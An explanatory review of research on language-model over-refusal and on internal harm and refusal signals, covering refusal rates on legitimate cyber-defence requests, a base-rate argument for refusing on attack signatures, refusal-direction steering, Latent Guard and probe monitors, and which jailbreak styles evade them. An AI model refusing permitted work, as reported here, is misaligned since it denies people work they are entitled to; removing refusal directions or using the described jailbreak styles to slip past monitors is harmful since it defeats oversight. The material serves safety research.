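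The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues counted generic advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so outright refusals were rarer.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but the requests came from real work and were not matched in pairs. Students analysing malware presumably use such words more than students reading logs, and the models refused 34.3% of malware requests and no log requests, so some of the difference may come from the task rather than the words.

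The listed words also explain only a small part of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained a listed word, and that those requests drew about 37 of the 291 refusals, or 13%.

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. Another used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a prompt's overall meaning and style) and reached 0.827. The researchers conclude that the models respond more to a request's general similarity to harmful content than to particular words.

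The low score for keywords is weak support for this, because a rare feature can't have a high AUROC however strongly the model reacts to it. The embedding result is more informative, but it doesn't separate harm recognition from a shortcut, because embeddings reflect subject, vocabulary and tone, and any of these could be driving the refusals. System hardening, which means closing security gaps, had the highest refusal rate at 43.8%, although it is among the most plainly defensive tasks.

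Surprisingly, the models refused requests more often when students said they were on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for other requests). When Campbell and colleagues rephrased the requests to remove these claims of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

This is the closest the study comes to a matched pair, and it suggests that the claim itself caused refusals. However, Campbell and colleagues describe rephrasing the requests that the models had refused. If they rephrased only those, part of the drop in refusals could be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it on a second try. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of authorisation with a listed word, but their figures imply that there were only about ten such requests.

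One proposed explanation is that attackers often falsely claim to be in a competition, so models learn to treat the claim as an attack signature. If so, the models' reaction might be reasonable, because a model can't check whether a user is really in a competition.

### When a signature is evidence of intent

A signature doesn't make a request harmful, but it can make harm more likely. Suppose that 1% of the prompts a model receives are harmful, and that some signature appears in 50% of those and in 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 are harmful and 500 of them carry the signature. Of the 99,000 harmless prompts, 495 carry it. So 500 of the 995 prompts with the signature are harmful, or about half. In terms of odds,

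$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{signature})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{signature})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.50}{0.005} \approx 1.01$$

The signature has raised the chance of harm from 1% to 50%. A model that ignored it would be throwing away useful information.

How useful it is depends on who is writing the prompts. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Harmful share of prompts with the signature |
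|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| Only 0.1% of all prompts are harmful | 9% |
| Attackers learn to avoid the signature and use it in 5% of harmful prompts | 9% |
| A storytelling app, where 20% of harmless prompts carry it | 2.5% |
| The cyber-defence competition, where no prompts are harmful | 0% |

Whether a given share justifies refusal depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If helping with a harmful request is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is better whenever the chance that the request is harmful exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. That threshold would justify refusal in the first three rows but not in the last two.

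Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses as a result. These classifiers are separate from the model, so their blocks aren't evidence of the model's judgement. False refusals can be common in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 scored 93% on the hardest GPQA questions when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the ones it refused. The score fell to 56% when those refusals counted as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of these harmless questions. An exam question has no attack signature, so the topic probably triggered the refusals.

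Handing a request to a weaker model burdens the user less than refusing it outright, so caution makes sense at a lower level of suspicion. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, makes roughly this argument. It accepts a switch to the older model on about 5% of ordinary queries in order to miss fewer attacks, while acknowledging that the vast majority of requests aren't malicious. A model can also ask what a requested item is for, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 sometimes does this before it starts work.

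The argument from base rates has an important limit because it considers only the signature, while a model can also use the content of the request. Answering a request for a soup recipe inside the role-play frame is harmless whatever the user intends, even though half of all prompts with that frame are harmful. Intent matters a great deal if the request is instead about resetting the password of an email account, and the signature is then a good reason for caution.

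This suggests a way to tell a sensible use of signatures from a shortcut. A model that treats a signature as evidence should become more cautious about ambiguous requests but remain about as willing to help with clearly harmless ones. A model that uses the signature as a shortcut would refuse more of both. By this standard, many of the refusals in the cyber-defence competition are defensible, since an attacker could have sent the same words. Refusals of WildJailbreak's human-checked prompts are much harder to defend, because three people read each prompt, including its frame, and found nothing harmful.

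Refusing a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe, gains very little even if the request is the first step of an attack. An attacker may set up a role-play, ask for something innocent, and only then make the harmful request, but the model can still refuse at that point.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a guard model used by Singapore's public service chatbots. The guard is a small general-purpose model instructed to read the whole conversation, set aside any fictional or academic framing, and judge the request that remains. Le, Goh and Tang tested it on 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts from real users, some of them forceful instructions that resemble attacks.

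| Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with these instructions | 87% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 74% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | 40% | 17% |
| PromptGuard | 16% | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report. ProtectAI and PromptGuard are small classifiers, while the other two are language models that can work through a request, so size and general ability could explain much of the gap. Still, the guards that examined the request caught more attacks than ProtectAI and raised far fewer false alarms, so catching attacks on this traffic didn't require reacting strongly to attack-like form.

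When attacks are rare, even a 2% false-positive rate means that many flagged prompts are harmless. Attacks made up 17% of Le and colleagues' test, and 89% of the prompts that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged were real attacks. If attacks were 1% of traffic and the model's error rates stayed the same, only about 28% of flagged prompts would be real attacks. The true figure would probably be higher, because Le and colleagues deliberately included harmless prompts that were easy to mistake for attacks.

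Their instructions also bring back surface cues, this time as signs that a request is harmless. Under them, the guard should flag a request to explain how phishing works but allow one to explain how to identify phishing emails. Words such as "identify" and "protect against" are taken to show a defensive purpose, but an attacker can add them as easily as a student can mention a competition.

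## Separate internal signals for harm and for refusal

A model that refuses a harmless prompt may have mistaken it for a harmful one, or it may have classified the prompt correctly and refused anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires separate measurements of the network's internal signals for harm and for refusal. Early work often assumed that a single direction represented both.

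### One direction that controls refusal

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. To find it, they subtracted a model's average activations for harmless prompts from its average activations for harmful ones, at the template tokens between the request and the reply. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

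A made-up network with two activations shows why. Suppose the activations average (1, 2) on harmless prompts, which the network answers, and (4, 6) on harmful prompts, which it refuses. The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A prompt's projection onto $r$ is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second, or 2.2 for the harmless average and 7.2 for the harmful one. Suppose the later layers start a refusal whenever the projection exceeds 5.

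*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for adding a direction and for removing it:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$$

$x$ is the prompt's activations, $x'$ is the changed activations, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and $x \cdot r$ is the projection of $x$ onto $r$. The table shows both formulas applied with $\alpha = 5$.

| Prompt | Activations | Projection | Reply |
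|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | (2, 1) | 2 | answers |
| Cake recipe, direction added | (5, 5) | 7 | refuses |
| Average harmful prompt | (4, 6) | 7.2 | refuses |
| Average harmful prompt, direction removed | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | answers |

The later layers of this network respond only to the projection, so a high value leads to a refusal whether it came from the prompt or the researcher. This applies to the second prompt even though its text still asks for a cake.

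*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that steering against the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 0%. The direction therefore accounted for most of the refusals in that test, but something else caused the rest. In models that reason in writing, the reasoning may be one cause, since Yang and colleagues found that it can sustain a refusal despite steering against it.

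These experiments show what controls refusal but not what triggers it. In the made-up network, harmful prompts might reach 7.2 because an earlier layer combined facts about consequences, or because it matched the word "forge". Adding or removing $r$ would have the same effect in either case.

The prompts used to calculate the direction have a similar problem. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, refusal or both.

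### Four groups of prompts and two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to distinguish internal signals for harm from those for refusal. They sorted instructions without jailbreak tactics into four groups, according to whether the instruction was harmful and whether the model refused it. Activations for refused harmful instructions formed one cluster, and those for accepted harmless instructions formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for each kind of mistake, accepting a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one.

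When a model answers a harmful prompt, the prompt's activations should be close to those of refused harmful prompts if activations group by harm, or to those of answered harmless prompts if they group by the model's decision.

Zhao and colleagues measured this at two positions. The first is the instruction token, the last token of the user's request. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so this is the first position where the network has processed the whole request. The second is the template token, the last formatting token before the reply. The tokens between them are the same for every request, so any difference between the two positions comes from further processing.

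| Group | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations group by harm at the instruction token and by the model's decision at the template token. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, and the instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake, refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones, grouped by harm in every model they tested.

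The paper points out a weakness in its own template-token result. The activations there might still represent harm, with the model wrong about some prompts. If the model misjudged a harmful prompt as safe, that prompt's activations would be close to those of safe prompts and the model would answer it, as in the table.

The instruction-token result has a different weakness. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful prompts when the template tokens are missing, and they used replies generated this way to decide which prompts counted as accepted. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated this step on 18 models and found that removing the template mostly made the replies incoherent and did not increase compliance. For Llama-3-8B, the group of accepted harmful prompts grew from 39 to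 226, but the share that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 prompts to 23.

If Zhao and colleagues' run went the same way, the model had not complied with most of their "accepted" harmful prompts. These prompts' closeness to the refused harmful prompts would then be unsurprising. This problem probably affects the harmless but refused group less, because an incoherent reply is unlikely to contain a standard refusal phrase. Mishra and colleagues kept the template for their tests, described in the next section, and still found different information at the two tokens.

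### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from activations at the instruction token and a refusal direction from activations at the template token. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the two directions did different things. They needed a task in which judging a request harmful would lead to a different reply than producing words of refusal.

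Zhao and colleagues rewrote each instruction as a statement of what the user wants, such as to make a cake. They then asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Normally, a model should refuse harmful requests and agree to harmless ones. Here, the correct answer is a word of agreement ("Certainly") when the request is harmful and a word of refusal ("No") when it is harmless.

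The last step was to steer the model while it answered. Making the model represent the request as more harmful should push its answer towards "Certainly", while steering along a direction that only promotes refusal words should push it towards "No".

| Request | Steering | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No |
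| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction added | No |

The best evidence about the harmfulness direction comes from combining this table with the ordinary steering result. Adding the direction makes the model refuse a plain request for a cake recipe, but when the user asks whether making a cake could cause harm, it changes the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Both results make sense if the direction leads the model to treat the request as harmful. If it instead promoted words of refusal, the answer would have stayed "No", and if it promoted words of agreement, the model would not have refused plain requests.

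Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is wrong. If the direction were a second harm signal, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly", so the change fits Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the direction directly triggers words that express refusal. This result is more informative than the one they emphasise, that the answer about a harmless request generally stays at "No". That is weak evidence by itself, because the answer was already "No" and a direction with no effect would have left it there.

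The steering result also answers the objection to the clustering result. If the refusal direction represented a judgement of harm, even a mistaken one, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. Clustering can't rule out that possibility because it compares different prompts, which may differ in topic, wording and difficulty as well as in harm. Steering changes the activations while the text stays the same, and the competing explanations predict opposite answers.

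The evidence is still limited, because a model that says "No" in this task is answering a question, not declining a request. The experiment shows that the refusal direction promotes a negative word when the model has to choose between two words, which may not be the same as deciding to withhold help.

### How far apart the directions are

In Llama 2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found both directions in five model families, but in Llama-3.1-8B the cosine depended strongly on the layer. The directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and least alike in layers 20 to 28.

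*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The size of that change nevertheless grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

The two studies used different models and also calculated the cosine differently. Chua and colleagues took both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only the token. Any harm information still present at the template token would appear in both directions and raise the cosine. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared the harm direction with the change that goes with refusing, which should contain less harm information. A low cosine is also poor evidence of separate functions without an experiment like reply inversion. Kwon concluded from XSTest that the functions were separate and later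 had to withdraw that conclusion.

If the signals for harm and refusal are separate, a jailbreak could work by lowering either one. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal reading, but the harm reading stayed high for some of them. Chua and colleagues measured three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27.

| Attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
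|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

Only the persona attack is consistent with the model recognising harm and helping anyway. With the other two, the harm reading at the instruction token had already failed, so a monitor that relied on it would probably have missed both attacks.

In Chua and colleagues' measurements of the rewriting attack, the rewritten requests raised activation along the refusal direction, but the model still complied. This conflicts with the simplest account of the refusal direction and with their own statement that successful attacks suppress it while the model processes the prompt. A high refusal reading at one late layer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

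### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build Latent Guard, one of the monitors that Karne later tested. It classifies a request from the model's activations at the instruction token, before the model writes anything, so it might identify harmful requests that the model is about to answer and harmless ones that the model is about to refuse.

The monitor needs very little training. By Mishra and colleagues' account, the original recipe takes 100 harmful requests that the model refused, from AdvBench and a similar benchmark called JailbreakBench, and 100 harmless ones that it answered, from Alpaca and the safe half of XSTest. It averages the activations of each set at every layer. The score for a new prompt $x$ is

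$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x), \mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h_\ell(x)$ is the prompt's activations after layer $\ell$ (with layer 0 the input to the first layer), $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the harmful average there and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ the harmless average. The monitor flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher.

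Suppose that at one layer the harmful average is (3, 1), the harmless average is (1, 3) and a new prompt's activations are (2, 1). The prompt's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the harmful average and 0.71 with the harmless one, a difference of 0.28. If the only other layer gave a difference of −0.08, the score would average the two to 0.10, and the monitor would flag the prompt. Every layer counts equally, including any where harm is hard to detect.

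In the first tests, Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model, and sometimes better. The largest advantage Zhao and colleagues highlight was on harmful requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion to get past its refusals. Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

The persuasive prompts were all harmful, so this comparison gives little evidence about false alarms. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that the models had refused, and report that Latent Guard did particularly well on them. But those prompts were plain instructions, and a monitor could correctly pass them and still flag harmless prompts written in a persuasive style. When Mishra and colleagues later matched the two monitors' false-alarm rates on reworded prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful ones than Latent Guard did.

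The original study also tested Latent Guard on models trained further to accept harmful instructions. The models' replies changed, but the harm signal stayed largely the same. This supports the separation of harm and refusal with a different kind of evidence from steering, because the training changed the network's parameters in the ordinary way and added nothing to the activations.

### Refusal without a harm reading, and the reverse

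A model can therefore refuse a request that it internally classes as harmless, as Kwon's probe had already suggested. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* likewise found that the activations for over-refused prompts overlapped with those for prompts the model had not refused. Something other than the measured harm signal must have contributed to such refusals. A surface cue is an obvious candidate, but none of these experiments identifies one.

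A model can also comply with a request that it classes as harmful, as the persona attack and the retrained models show. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In Karne's study, Gemma's harm reading usually fell along with its refusals when the wording became milder, so a model that answers a harmful request has often not classed it as harmful. For cases where the reading stays high, some researchers have tried training models to link the harm and refusal signals, as a later section describes.

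The harmfulness direction may track vocabulary or style rather than the meaning of a request, because the two collections of prompts behind it differ in these as well as in harm. Reply inversion doesn't rule this out. If the direction represented only the presence of dangerous-sounding words, adding it to a cake request would make the model respond as if the request contained such words, and a model that judges harm by vocabulary would then answer "Certainly".

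Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. The model may have learned to judge each kind of harm separately but respond to them all in the same way. But fraud and violence have different vocabularies, so directions that tracked only words would also vary between categories.

Activations at the final token of the instruction depend heavily on which token it is. If most harmful prompts in a collection end in a word and most harmless ones end in a full stop, the difference between their average activations will partly reflect punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated harm directions this way for 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the harm readings.

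The researchers then removed the average effect of each final token. The remaining harm readings still correlated between models trained with the same recipe, averaging 0.74 across 21 of the recipes after a statistical correction. The direction therefore consistently reflected something besides the final token. This could be harm or another feature of the wording.

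## Whether the harm signal is a judgement or a planned refusal

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts before the model replies could be measuring either the model's judgement of what the request asks for or its planned refusal. If it measures the planned refusal, it is not an independent check on the model, because its reading will be low for any harmful request that the model is about to answer.

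Mishra and colleagues tested whether a harm reading contains a judgement of harm or a planned refusal, using 15 open chat models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2. They compared 38 "readers", which are ways of turning activations into a harm score. Half used activations at the instruction token and half at the template token. The readers included Latent Guard, trained probes and several refusal directions.

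### Two ingredients in one score

Mishra and colleagues write a monitor's score as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

$s_m(x)$ is the score for prompt $x$ from a monitor built on model $m$. The judgement $J_m$ combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic, the requested act and the context. The plan $P_m$ rises with the model's probability of refusing. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ set how much $J_m$ and $P_m$ contribute to the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder.

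We can't tell from a monitor's accuracy how much weight its signal gives to the model's judgement of harm and how much to its plan to refuse, because the two nearly always agree on ordinary test prompts. The typical model in this study refused 94% of ordinary harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so a monitor that measured only the plan or only the judgement would look almost perfect on such a test. Nobody can solve for the weights directly either, because the model forms its plan from the same features of the request that it uses to judge harm.

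The two kinds of monitor differ on harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* used such prompts for its clustering test, but the harmful prompts that a model answers may be milder than those it refuses. Mishra and colleagues wanted to control for this difference in severity, so they compared each model's decisions with those of the other models.

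The test used 1,048 prompts, 410 of them harmful, from sources that the readers had not been trained on. Among the harmful prompts, Latent Guard's score at the instruction token predicted with an AUROC of 0.71 which ones the model would refuse. This is weaker evidence of a planned refusal than it looks, because a word-count classifier with no access to the model reached 0.62. That classifier scores a prompt only by its words and two-word phrases. Some harmful prompts look worse than others, and models in general refuse those more often.

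So Mishra and colleagues compared refused and answered prompts only where the same share of the other models had refused them.

| AUROC of Latent Guard's score for the model's own refusals | Instruction token | Template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Harmful prompts, equally refused by other models | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Harmless prompts, equally refused by other models | 0.62 | 0.80 |

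With this control, the score at the template token still followed the model's own decisions in 14 of the 15 models, but the score at the instruction token clearly did so in only six. However, the control did not change the median for harmless prompts, and most of those six models refuse often. The instruction token may therefore carry some of the planned refusal when a model over-refuses, which is when an independent judgement would be most useful.

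### Prompts on which two models disagree

The main test takes two models, A and B, and keeps only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of A's score for A's refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose there are four such prompts. The table gives three invented scores, one that is the same for both models and two that differ between them.

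| Prompt | Refused by | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the shared score, a prompt that A refused ranks higher than one that B refused in three of the four pairings, so $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.75. The prompt that B refused ranks higher in the remaining pairing, so $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.25 and the statistic is 0. Any shared score gives 0, however well it detects harm, because each pairing that raises $\pi_{AB}$ lowers $\pi_{BA}$ by the same amount.

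With separate scores, A's refusals win all four pairings on A's score, and B's win three of four on B's. The statistic is then 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75. A positive value means each model's score tends to follow that model's own decisions.

For Latent Guard's score, the median over pairs of models was +0.04 at the instruction token and +0.23 at the template token. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that each model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word, which is about as direct a measure of a planned refusal as they could get, and it scored 0.45. By that standard, Latent Guard's score follows the plan about half as closely at the template token and less than a tenth as closely at the instruction token. The interval around +0.04 runs from 0.02 to 0.06, so the link at the instruction token is small but probably real.

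The plan appears partway through the network. When Mishra and colleagues read the template token layer by layer, the statistic was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers and 0.23–0.26 in the last 30%.

### A plan that all the models share

The statistic cancels anything the models have in common, including a shared plan to refuse. If all 15 models planned to refuse the same prompts for the same reasons, that part of their plans would look like a judgement. Each pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans are not identical, but the test can't rule out that they partly overlap.

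An experiment can distinguish a harm judgement from a planned refusal by changing how often a model refuses and checking whether the harm reading changes too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained harm probes on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 further-trained versions of those models. The extra training data was harmless, such as everyday instructions, code or school maths problems, but in 84 versions it raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

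At the instruction token, the probes' separation between harmful and harmless requests was 97–113% of the original in every version, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the template token, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

If the reading at the instruction token were mainly a plan to refuse, shared or not, it should have shrunk in models that had largely stopped refusing. Further training itself disturbs the template token, so not all of the loss there is due to weakened refusals. A probe for the length of the request kept only 58% of its separation at that token in the versions with weakened refusals and 72% in the rest. The harm reading at that token differed much more between the two groups.

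Similar evidence comes from base models, which have had no refusal training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared base models, their chat versions, and chat versions whose refusal direction others had removed. Removing that direction changed the AUROC of a harm direction by at most 0.003, and the AUROC varied by at most 0.013 across the three versions in a model family. A plan to refuse can hardly explain a harm reading in a base model. The models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters in the main comparison.

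Both studies trained their probes on blunt harmful requests and everyday harmless ones. A probe that had learned to detect blunt wording would also keep working after the models stopped refusing. The results are therefore evidence against the signal being a planned refusal, but they don't show that it is a judgement of harm.

### Requests reworded to mislead

On ordinary held-out prompts, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even the word-count classifier reached 0.96–0.98. These prompts were too easy to show how good the judgement is, so Mishra and colleagues assembled 2,248 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer but whose original label still applies.

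| Component | Prompts | Change to the original request | Typical refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, surface rewording | 662 | Slang, dialect, technical terms, misspellings or question form | 65% |
| Harmful, persuasive framing | 750 | An argument that makes the request sound legitimate | 5% |
| Harmful, jailbreak style | 300 | Tactics that people use to get around safeguards | 24% |
| Harmless, jailbreak style | 300 | The same tactics around a harmless request | 4% |
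| Harmless, alarming words | 236 | One or two words made to sound violent or criminal | 4% |

The first four components come from SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak. For the fifth, Claude Sonnet 5.5 altered everyday instructions, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked that each still made the same harmless request. One altered instruction asks for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination". The researchers read only ten of these pairs themselves and found about two weak.

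Another alarming prompt shows the difference between the two tokens. It asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused, and Latent Guard flagged the prompt only at the template token, matching the refusal.

### How many harmful prompts each monitor caught

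Mishra and colleagues treated each model's own refusals as a detector and compared the monitors with it at the same false-alarm rate. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The typical model refused 4.5% of the 536 harmless prompts. Latent Guard had its original 100 examples of each class, while the probes and the word-count and embedding classifiers had 2,000.

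| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Models where it clearly beat the refusals | Models where it clearly did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 23% | 0 | 13 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 44% | 12 | 0 |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 31% | 1 | 1 |
| Neural-network probe, instruction token | 36% | 2 | 2 |
| Word-count classifier | 24% | 1 | 11 |
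| Sentence-embedding classifier, linear | 33% | 2 | 1 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, neural network | 35% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 9 | 2 |
| Jev, a hosted decision model | 67% | 15 | 0 |

At the instruction token, Latent Guard did no better than a word-count classifier, which ranked the prompts better overall (AUROC 0.75 against 0.62). Increasing Latent Guard's data to 2,000 examples of each class raised its AUROC only to 0.65, and it caught 24%.

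The probes did better, but they only matched the sentence-embedding classifiers, which use embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model and no information from the chat model. This tie means that the chat model's activations at this token gave little useful information about harm beyond what a much smaller text encoder provides. The probes may still detect more than vocabulary, because embeddings also reflect meaning.

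Many of the missed prompts can be identified as harmful. Jev, which answers a yes-or-no question about a prompt using a written definition of harm, caught 67% at the same false-alarm rate, including about half of those the models answered. Its developer has not published its size or training data, so we can't tell from this result how a chat model could do as well.

These results seem to contradict the original claim that Latent Guard matches or beats Llama Guard 3, particularly on persuasive prompts. Thresholds probably explain much of the conflict. At its standard threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain form. But it still ranked the persuasive versions above harmless prompts almost as reliably as the plain ones, with AUROC falling by at most 0.03, so a lower threshold catches many of them.

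A lenient threshold also helps explain why a harm reading can seem to persist through a jailbreak. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts instead, a linear probe flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak-style prompts that models had answered. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, about eight times the models' own false-alarm rate.

Latent Guard's original threshold had a similar problem on jailbreak-style prompts. For Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% of the harmful prompts but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. For Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% and flagged 3%. Flagging prompts at random would give miss and false-alarm rates that add up to 100%. Latent Guard's added up to 78–96% across the 15 models, so it mostly failed to distinguish harmful from harmless requests inside the jailbreak framing.

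### Where the gain at the template token comes from

Moving Latent Guard to the template token raised its catch from 23% to 44%, which is more than the models' refusals caught. A monitor can only gain on refusals by catching harmful prompts that the model answered, and it loses whatever it misses among those that the model refused:

$$\Delta = -\hat{\pi}(1-h_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\hat{\pi})\,h_{\text{ans}}$$

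$\Delta$ is the gain, $\hat{\pi}$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused (median 0.32), and $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{ans}}$ are the shares that the monitor caught among the refused prompts (median 0.94) and the answered ones (median 0.18). At these medians, the monitor loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 points, on the refused prompts and gains 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, on the answered ones, for a net gain of about 10 points.

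But Mishra and colleagues report a median gain of 7.4 points, while subtracting the median catch rates in the table gives 12. These figures are all correct, because the median of the differences can differ from the difference between the medians. Suppose refusals catch 10%, 30% and 50% in three models, and a monitor catches 12%, 45% and 52%. The median catch rates are 15 points apart, but the gains are 2, 15 and 2 points, so the median gain is 2. The equation is exact within a single model. For Gemma-3-27B, it gives 16.4 points, and the measured gain was 16.3.

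Much of this gain is an improvement over the method of counting refusals, not over the model. Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by phrase matching, as Kwon did, and treated every other reply as an answer. They then had a language model label 135 of three models' supposed answers to harmful prompts. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

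If 10% of the supposed answers are harmful, about 7 of every 100 harmful prompts got a harmful answer. Out of the same 100, the monitor caught about 12 that the phrase list counted as answered. Even if it caught every harmful answer, those would account for only a little over half of these catches. This upper limit is rough because the audit was small. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of twelve replies to prompts caught in this way. Three or four complied outright, two were refusals that the phrase list missed, and about half hedged or cleaned up the request.

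Phrase matching fails more often on some sets of replies than on others. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a standard phrase list against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models, and the list missed 41 of 94 refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90% of replies. Counting refusals more accurately would raise the share of Mishra and colleagues' harmful prompts that refusals catch. That would shrink the template token's gain over refusals and probably leave the instruction token further behind them.

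Two more results suggest that the template-token monitor mainly measures the model's plan to refuse. Readers that Mishra and colleagues built as refusal directions caught 40–45% of the harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard. Of all 38 readers, only those with a disagreement statistic of at least 0.25 on the reworded prompts consistently beat the refusals. A reading of the plan can beat the refusals because it is graded, so it also picks up prompts that the model came close to refusing.

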